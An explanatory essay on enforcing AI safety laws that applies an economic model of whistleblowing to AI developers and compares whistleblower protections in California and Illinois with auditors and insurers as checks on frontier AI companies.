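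In the inspection game, high compliance gives inspectors a reason to stop looking, but it can also make whistleblowing more likely. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, a 2017 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson, models this effect. People in the model choose how far to take some harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion, and then meet a partner at random. The law sets an upper limit on the behaviour. People do better when their partner behaves much as they do. A law-abiding person therefore gains from reporting a partner who exceeds the limit, because the authorities then force the partner back down to it. Lawbreakers keep quiet, since an investigation would expose them too.

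In a simplified example, breaking the law brings a gain of 2 and a fine of 5 if caught, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 40 percent. Inspectors catch 5 percent of violators, and every law-abiding partner reports the violations that inspectors miss.

| Share of people who comply | Chance of getting caught, with inspectors | Chance without inspectors |
|---|---|---|
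| 90% | 90.5% | 90% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 24% | 20% |

Removing the inspectors makes almost no difference when 90 percent comply. If only 20 percent comply, breaking the law is advantageous even with inspectors, because few people can safely report anyone.

A law that is far stricter than common practice can therefore backfire. If a new limit suddenly puts 80 percent of people in breach, they can no longer report one another, and some who obeyed the old limit may not obey the new one. Acemoglu and Jackson conclude that lawmakers can do better by tightening a law gradually. In the example, a limit that puts only 30 percent in breach leaves violators with a 71.5 percent chance of getting caught, so they comply, and lawmakers can then tighten the limit again.

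American AI laws have mostly copied what leading developers already did, which in this model makes reporting more likely. The model also suggests a danger when a whole team gradually drifts out of compliance, because if everyone who knows about a skipped safety test helped to skip it, no one can report it without confessing. The model leaves out much of what deters real whistleblowers, such as the risk of losing their jobs and friends. It also assumes that the authorities act on every report, but a regulator that has lost its investigators may not act even on an excellent tip.

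### What the law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Employees who are punished can sue, ask a court to stop the retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. An engineer in another department who finds a problem would have to use California's general whistleblower law.

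Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries to their directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Employees can also call the attorney general's hotline. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. The FRONTIER Act would not give employees a way to report violations either, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

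SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the attorney general's annual summaries of employees' reports begin only in 2027. Even then, the number of reports will be hard to interpret. If there are none, developers may be complying, employees may be afraid to report, or the few people the law covers may have seen nothing to report.

Older evidence from corporate fraud suggests that protection alone may not persuade many people to report wrongdoing. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14 percent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but a reward, which SB 53 does not offer, would at least offset some of the risk to a whistleblower's career.

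### After five years without an incident

| | Auditor | Insurer | Whistleblower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer in Illinois, a central pool in Gujarat's trial | The developer, through its premium | Nobody, and the employee may lose a career |
| What the checker gains from looking | The same fee whether or not the audit finds anything, unless accuracy earns a bonus | Fewer claims to pay | No money under SB 53, only a clear conscience or a safer employer |
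| Who checks the checker | A licensing body or back-checkers, where they exist | Financial regulators, and courts when victims claim | Investigators who test the allegation |
| After five years without incidents | Cheaper and more routine audits | Lower premiums and probably less monitoring | More people free to report if staff still follow the rules, fewer if whole teams have drifted |

Of the three, auditors are probably the most likely to become less rigorous in a quiet period. A developer that expects a clean report has little reason to pay for a thorough one. Industrial plants in Gujarat, for example, bought pollution audits for less than the cost of taking the measurements. Insurers have a stronger reason to keep checking, but only for losses they could pay. Whistleblowing costs almost nothing to maintain and may become more effective as compliance spreads, but whistleblowers' reports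 can't be scheduled and cover only what they happen to see.

Auditors, insurers and whistleblowers can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. An insurer could hire the auditor, who would then answer to someone with money at stake. An employee can report that an auditor never saw the worst test results, which an insurer could not discover from the published summary.

Auditors, insurers and whistleblowers cannot fully replace a public agency. The agency still has to repeat a sample of the auditors' tests, make sure that insurers can pay, and investigate what employees report. A government that cuts its own inspections and relies on private checkers should protect the small staff that does this work, even if it cuts almost everything else.
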